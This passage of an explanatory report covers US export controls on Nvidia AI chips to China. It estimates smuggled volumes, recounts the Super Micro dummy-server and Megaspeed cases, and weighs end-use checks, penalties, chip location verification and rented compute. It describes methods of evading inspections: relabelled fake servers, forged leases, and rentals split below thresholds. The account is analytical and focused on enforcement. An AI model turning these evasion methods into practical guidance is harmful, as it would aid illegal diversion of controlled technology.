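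The purchase itself is generally legal. The headquarters test does not apply inside the United States, so even a subsidiary of a Beijing company can buy H100s for a data center in Virginia and rent them out over a network.

Before November 19, 2026, the American subsidiary could ship the chips to an independent Malaysian company without a license, as any other seller could. But it needed a license to ship them to its own data center in Malaysia, because its ultimate parent was in China. A sale to a Malaysian company now normally needs a license too.

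"Chinese-owned" also covers more companies than the legal category does. A California company owned by a Chinese citizen, with no parent company in China, may fall outside the headquarters test and even qualify for the exemption for American buyers in the five newly restricted countries. Whether a deal was legal therefore depends on the corporate structure, the date and what the seller knew about the final user.

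### How many chips

The court cases allow a rough count of the chips prosecutors have found. Lenovo's price in the Houston case was about $23,000 per chip, so the $50 million worth that reportedly reached China would be about 2,200 chips. Lui allegedly paid about $281,000 per server, so at eight chips per server, $300 million would buy about 8,500 chips.

In the Super Micro case, Dennis reports that prosecutors traced $510 million worth of servers to China. Some contained the newer and more expensive B200, so the table uses an assumed price of $300,000 to $500,000 per eight-chip server.

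| Case | Basis for the count | Approximate number of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | H100s bought from Super Micro | 200 |
| Tampa | A100s allegedly exported | 400 |
| Houston | $50 million reaching China, by prosecutors' estimate | 2,200 |
| October 2026 | $300 million of servers allegedly smuggled | 8,500 |
| Super Micro | $510 million of servers allegedly diverted | 8,000 to 14,000 |
| Total | | 19,000 to 25,000 |

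Most of these chips appear only in allegations and the prices are approximate, but the total is probably well below the real number. A prosecution requires investigators to notice the shipment, prove what someone knew and find a defendant they can arrest. When a foreign company resells its own servers to China, there may never be a defendant they can arrest. Cases also take years. The September 2026 indictment of Lui concerned conduct in 2023 and 2024. Some cases may also have been blocked. People inside the Commerce Department told CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) that its leaders had impeded investigations and that cases had "died inside Commerce". The two departments say their record is extremely strong.

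The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The estimate's main weakness is that it relies on press investigations and other partial evidence, and on assumptions about how much smuggling nobody had reported. A modest change in the assumed share of undetected smuggling changes the total by tens of thousands of chips, and traders who talk to reporters may exaggerate or describe the same stock twice.

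The low estimate of 10,000 chips is hard to reconcile with the later indictment of Lui. EarthMade allegedly received $176 million in ten months of 2024. If all of that money paid for servers at the price above, it bought about 5,000 chips, and one small California company would account for half of the low estimate for that year. If the charges are true, the real figure was probably well above 10,000, but they give little indication of whether it was closer to 50,000 or 300,000.

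The *Financial Times* instead relied on sales contracts, company filings and people with direct knowledge of the deals. It reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. At $500,000 per server of eight B200s, that would be about 16,000 chips. This figure depends less on guesses about unseen trade, but it covers only the sellers that the reporters found, and the contracts don't prove that the chips were delivered.

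Legal sales were worth more than smuggled ones. Nvidia reported $17.1 billion in revenue from China, including Hong Kong, for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. At Lenovo's price, 140,000 smuggled chips would have cost about $3.2 billion, a little under a fifth of that.

The gap in computing power was much smaller. Nvidia's main legal AI chip for China in 2024 was the H20, which needed no license until April 2025 and has a TPP of 2,368, about a seventh of the H100's. If all the smuggled chips were as powerful as the H100, the median estimate of 140,000 would equal about 940,000 H20s. The research firm SemiAnalysis had forecast that Nvidia would deliver about a million H20s to China that year. Smuggling may therefore have brought in nearly as much raw computing power as legal H20 deliveries, although the H20's large memory makes it better at running models than its TPP alone would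 indicate.

Licensed sales of the H200 could reverse this. BIS caps each exporter's sales at half the computing power the exporter has supplied for use in the United States, which is far more than any estimate of smuggling.

### Nvidia's position

Nvidia long played down the problem. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of AI chip diversion and pointed out that the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tons. That weight makes smuggling in luggage implausible, but it isn't relevant to the method in the court cases, in which freight companies moved pallets of servers with false papers.

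After the *Financial Times* report, Nvidia argued that data centers built from smuggled parts were a losing proposition because it serviced only authorized products. When the Justice Department announced the Houston case, Nvidia instead promised to work with the government and customers to prevent second-hand smuggling, as Axios' *DOJ* (2025) reported. But Hsu ordered 2,400 chips from Lenovo, a major computer maker, so the second-hand market does not explain that purchase.

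Newer chips have reportedly reached China too. *Before We Close the NVIDIA Case, Did Anyone Open It?* (Wu, 2026) says Bloomberg reported that some chips of the Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, had turned up in a Shanghai data center. Their presence would show that the controls had failed somewhere, but not who bought the chips or how they got there.

Huang changed his position before a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, and said he now believes that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company (Newsweek, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026).

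## Can the United States check where chips go and punish diversion?

The United States can inspect chips abroad and prosecute people who divert them, but it depends on other countries for both, because inspections require the host government's consent and prosecutors need to be able to arrest the defendant.

### How an end-use check works

BIS inspects buyers through end-use checks, before it grants a license or after the goods arrive. In a pre-license check, an officer visits the proposed buyer to see whether the company occupies the address it gave, has a business that needs the goods and has somewhere to run them. In a post-shipment verification, an officer compares serial numbers with the shipping records and asks how the buyer uses the equipment. If any is missing, the officer asks who has it now.

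Export control officers, who are BIS agents stationed at US embassies and consulates, make many of these visits. Agents based in the United States make others on short trips, and embassy trade staff also help.

US officials have no police powers abroad, so a check needs the host government's consent. In China the commerce ministry arranges the visits and sends its own officials along. The ministry had blocked checks for about two years when BIS announced a new policy in October 2022. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS begins moving the company onto its Unverified List, and after another 60 days it begins moving the company to the Entity List. China allowed checks again soon after the announcement.

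Sellers can't use a license exception to ship goods to a company on the Unverified List, and they must get a signed statement from the company before shipping even goods that need no license. If a check goes badly, BIS can also refuse the license, open an investigation or blacklist the company.

Until November 2026, this system worked poorly for chips in Southeast Asia. Most sales there involved no license application, so they did not prompt a pre-license check. Servers flown from Taiwan to Malaysia did not normally generate a US export declaration either, so BIS might not know there was a shipment to verify. The new license requirement gives BIS the buyer's name in advance, but someone still has to visit to carry out the check.

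### Officers and money

BIS reported more than 1,500 end-use checks in fiscal year 2023, a record at the time. The checks covered every kind of controlled product, from machine tools to aircraft parts. BIS has had about a dozen export control officers abroad. If they had made all those checks themselves, each would have completed about one every two working days. The Center for a New American Security noted in 2025 that a single officer covered Southeast Asia and Australasia.

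Congress gave BIS about $235 million for fiscal year 2026, up from $191 million the year before. This budget covers licensing and rule-writing as well as enforcement. In the Super Micro case, the servers that prosecutors say went to China in a few weeks of 2025 were worth more than twice BIS's 2026 budget.

BIS has also lost experienced people. In the summer of 2025, Reuters reported that posts for export control officers in China were vacant and that the acting head of the enforcement office was retiring. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* put staff turnover at nearly 20 percent and said BIS was processing about 25 percent fewer licenses. This matters more now that BIS must review sales to five more countries.

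### The dummy servers

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Super Micro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, general manager of its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, they had a Southeast Asian company order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and pose as the final user. A logistics firm allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

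Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew. They put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang is also accused of arranging a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made the buyer appear to have enough data-center space for its purchases.

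The defendants allegedly filled warehouses with thousands of "dummy" servers, which were nonworking replicas. EconoTimes reports that the company's auditors recorded 2,107 servers in August 2025, but prosecutors say the real ones had already gone to China. Sun allegedly supplied photographs and videos to an auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the buyer, according to the indictment, as quoted by KEYT.

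That December the Commerce Department planned its own post-shipment verification. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker preparing some of the same dummies, using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers and attach new ones. Sun then allegedly answered questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether it fooled the inspectors.

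Sun pleaded guilty on October 8, 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). AsiaOne's article of the same title (2026) reports that the four counts include conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The obstruction count was not among the original charges. A plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to November 12, requires Sun to provide information and testimony if prosecutors ask. His sentencing is set for September 2027.

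Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large in Taiwan. Sun's plea establishes his guilt on those counts but proves nothing against the other two. Super Micro is not a defendant. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, has said the alleged conduct broke company policy and deceived the company.

If the allegations are true, the inspections were weak because they relied on counting boxes and reading labels. An inspector who chose servers at random and switched them on would be much more likely to detect dummy servers. If every server were a dummy, testing one would be enough. If only a tenth were dummies, testing ten servers would miss them all about 35 percent of the time, and testing thirty would miss them all about 4 percent of the time.

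Electricity use is another clue. A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts, so 2,107 such servers at full load would draw about 21 megawatts, which would be hard to fake on a utility bill. A buyer can say the servers haven't been installed yet, but that becomes less believable as months pass.

### Megaspeed and the dispute inside Commerce

Megaspeed is a Singaporean company that US officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips. The Departments of Commerce and Justice say that Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring found suspicious activity. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. Later that month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department has led the criminal investigation since then.

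The statement does not include the inspectors' findings. No charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia had been reported by November 11, 2026, nearly a year and a half after the check, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). The check shows that Singapore will sometimes help US inspectors even though it does not enforce other countries' unilateral controls.

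CBS News' sources said that dozens of Commerce Department investigations into Nvidia chips nearly stopped in 2025 because of interference by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and others. Raw Story's *'This stinks to high heavens'* (2026) relays one source's claim that there had been "50 or 60 investigations" and that officials cut them back after repeated meetings with Nvidia executives. Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026) quotes the report as saying that investigators grew so frustrated that they began passing cases to the FBI. A former law enforcement official said the Super Micro case also began at Commerce.

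Lutnick's spokesman called any claim that he had interfered "completely false". Nvidia did not respond to CBS.

Some of the dispute concerns Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs BIS. In the summer of 2025 Nvidia's chief counsel, Tim Teter, called him to ask whether BIS was involved in Singapore's detention of Alice Huang. According to Bloomberg reporting cited by Raw Story, BIS staff had to send every request concerning Nvidia through Kessler over the following weeks. That August Teter emailed agents on the Megaspeed case, saying Kessler had allowed him to contact them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since admitted an affair with Alice Huang. Nvidia says Teter did not know of it when he called.

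In both accounts, cases moved from Commerce to the Justice Department, but the accounts differ about why. The *New York Times* reported that Commerce paused its Megaspeed inquiry after the Justice Department asked for the case. An agency may do that simply to avoid disrupting a criminal investigation. Commerce still did some work on chips in this period. It scheduled the Super Micro inspection for December 2025, and a BIS agent helped build the Houston case.

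The insiders' numbers are harder to dismiss. Prosecutors have brought charges in six investigations, while the source described 50 or 60. This gap does not prove interference, since many investigations properly end without charges and some may still be open. The joint statement comes from the departments whose conduct is in question, and CBS' sources are anonymous. Internal records could settle much of the dispute. *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that senior House Democrats asked Lutnick for those records by December 1. CBS News reports that he is due to testify about Nvidia on December 17.

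### Punishing a diverter

A criminal conviction for breaking export controls requires proof that the defendant acted willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was illegal. BIS can impose civil fines for many violations without proving intent. Elaborate concealment, such as relabeling fake servers, helps prosecutors prove willfulness because it is clearly deliberate. They have much less evidence of willfulness when a foreign company simply resells its own servers, and that company may also be beyond the reach of U.S. authorities.

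Neither Taiwan nor China has an extradition treaty with the United States. Even where a treaty exists, it usually covers only conduct that is a crime in both countries, and breaking a US licensing rule may not be a crime in the other country. Investigators can wait for a suspect to travel somewhere they can be arrested, or ask the other government to prosecute under its own fraud or smuggling laws.

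Conspiring to violate the export control statute carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says Hsu faced up to 10 years in the Houston case and that his company could be fined up to twice its gross gain. In a civil case, BIS can fine a company twice the value of the transaction or a fixed sum of under $400,000, whichever is greater.

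Suppose a broker buys servers for $10 million and sells them in China for $15 million. If caught, the broker loses the $5 million profit and pays a $20 million civil fine. The scheme is profitable on average if the chance of being caught and made to pay is below one in five. If the fine were twice the profit, the threshold would be one in three. For a broker in Shanghai with no assets that American courts can reach, the chance of having to pay is close to zero. A broker living in California also risks prison, which probably matters more than the fine.

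Commerce and Justice say that monetary penalties in export control cases have risen eighteen-fold since the Biden administration, but they give no dollar amounts. BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so eighteen times the Biden-era total would be more than $5.4 billion. The comparison may use a narrower measure than total penalties.

### Checks by sellers and host governments

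Sellers know their customers better than BIS does, and in May 2025 BIS published guidance on the warning signs of chip diversion. These include a buyer that bought no such chips before October 2022 and one that will not say who will use them. BIS also tells sellers to check whether a data center has the power, cooling and space to run the chips it has ordered.

Senators argued in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia's duty to check its customers "cannot be waived or outsourced". BIS guidance treats "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding bad news, as an aggravating factor.

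The obvious weakness of relying on sellers to check is that they earn money from the sale. Super Micro's compliance team noticed the risk and stopped some shipments, which is more than BIS had managed by then, as far as the public record shows. But the team allegedly had to overcome forged leases, which gave a false answer to the question BIS tells sellers to ask, and a board member who wanted the sales to go through. An outside auditor whom the buyer cannot choose or entertain would be harder to defeat.

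Governments in the region can act where the United States can't. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit, with 30 days' notice, for the export, transshipment or transit of high-performance AI chips of US origin. Malaysian customs officers can open a container and Malaysian police can arrest the shipper without any dispute over enforcing foreign law in Malaysia. However, the permit does not cover resale inside Malaysia, and the government has reasons not to be too strict because it also wants to attract data centers.

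### Measuring where a chip is

A chip could also help prove its own location. A landmark, which is a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the result, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes to arrive.

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal had at most 5 milliseconds to travel each way, so the chip is within 1,000 km. In general:

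maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

Cables bend and equipment adds delay, so the chip is normally much closer than this limit. Someone can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away, but they can't make it seem nearer because no signal travels faster than light.

For a landmark in Singapore, the results would look like this:

| Round trip | Chip is within | What this means |
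|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 200 km | It may be in Johor and can't be in mainland China |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | It still can't be in mainland China |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | It could just be on Hainan, China's southernmost province |
| 40 ms | 4,000 km | It could be in Shanghai |

A smuggler could try a faster link. Signals sent by radio or between satellites travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a reply within the 10-millisecond limit could come from up to 1,500 km away, which still excludes Hainan. The method works less well near China's borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from China, so a landmark there would need a reply in under 1.5 milliseconds to rule out China. A slow reply alone also doesn't prove that a chip is too far away, because network congestion could have caused the delay.

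A smuggler can disconnect a chip, as critics point out, but a chip that stops responding gives inspectors a reason to visit. Missing responses from the 2,107 servers in the Super Micro audit could have raised an alarm months before the Commerce inspection, because a dummy server has no key to sign with. The alarm would not have recovered the real servers or shown where they had gone.

A smuggler could extract a chip's secret key and use it to run a fake chip in Malaysia that answers in the real one's place. If each chip has its own key, the smuggler has to repeat this difficult work for every chip. Forwarding the challenge to the real chip in China fails because the round trip takes too long.

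Nvidia objects to mandatory controls built into its chips. In August 2025 it argued that back doors and "kill switches", which let someone disable a chip remotely, would give hackers a target and damage trust in American technology. Days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company over alleged security risks in the H20. This objection is strong against remote shutdown but much weaker against a timing test, which needs only a signed reply from the chip, not the power to control it. Customers may still dislike any mandatory contact with an outside server, and some secure facilities do not connect to the internet.

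Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It would require location verification on advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law, and require exporters to tell BIS if they learn of a diversion. In December 2025, Nvidia presented software it had built that can estimate a chip's location, partly from signal delay. Customers choose whether to install it, and a smuggler is unlikely to. BIS could instead make installation a condition of licenses for the five newly restricted countries.

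### Why renting is harder to check

None of these methods works well for rented computing. Suppose a data center in Johor rents 1,000 H100s to a company in Beijing, enough to exceed the threshold in section 744.24. An officer who visits will find the right servers, with genuine serial numbers, running in the right building. The electricity bill will show nothing unusual, and a location test will correctly place the chips in Johor.

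The violation would appear only in contracts, payment records and customer accounts. The operator may treat these as confidential, and local privacy law may limit what it can show a foreign official. The customer of record could be a new company in Singapore with an undisclosed parent in Beijing. The officer would then need to trace the company's ownership or find out who is logging in, and a user in Beijing can hide their location by connecting through a computer in another country.

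A rental can also begin and end within days, while an end-use check takes weeks to arrange. And a customer can keep each rental below the threshold by using several operators. Three unrelated operators could each rent 700 H100s to the same Chinese company, for a total of 2,100, which is well above the threshold. Training one model across separate sites is slower and more difficult, but a company that only wants to run finished models for its users could split the work easily. Each operator's records would look legal, and BIS would have to compare all three to notice the total.
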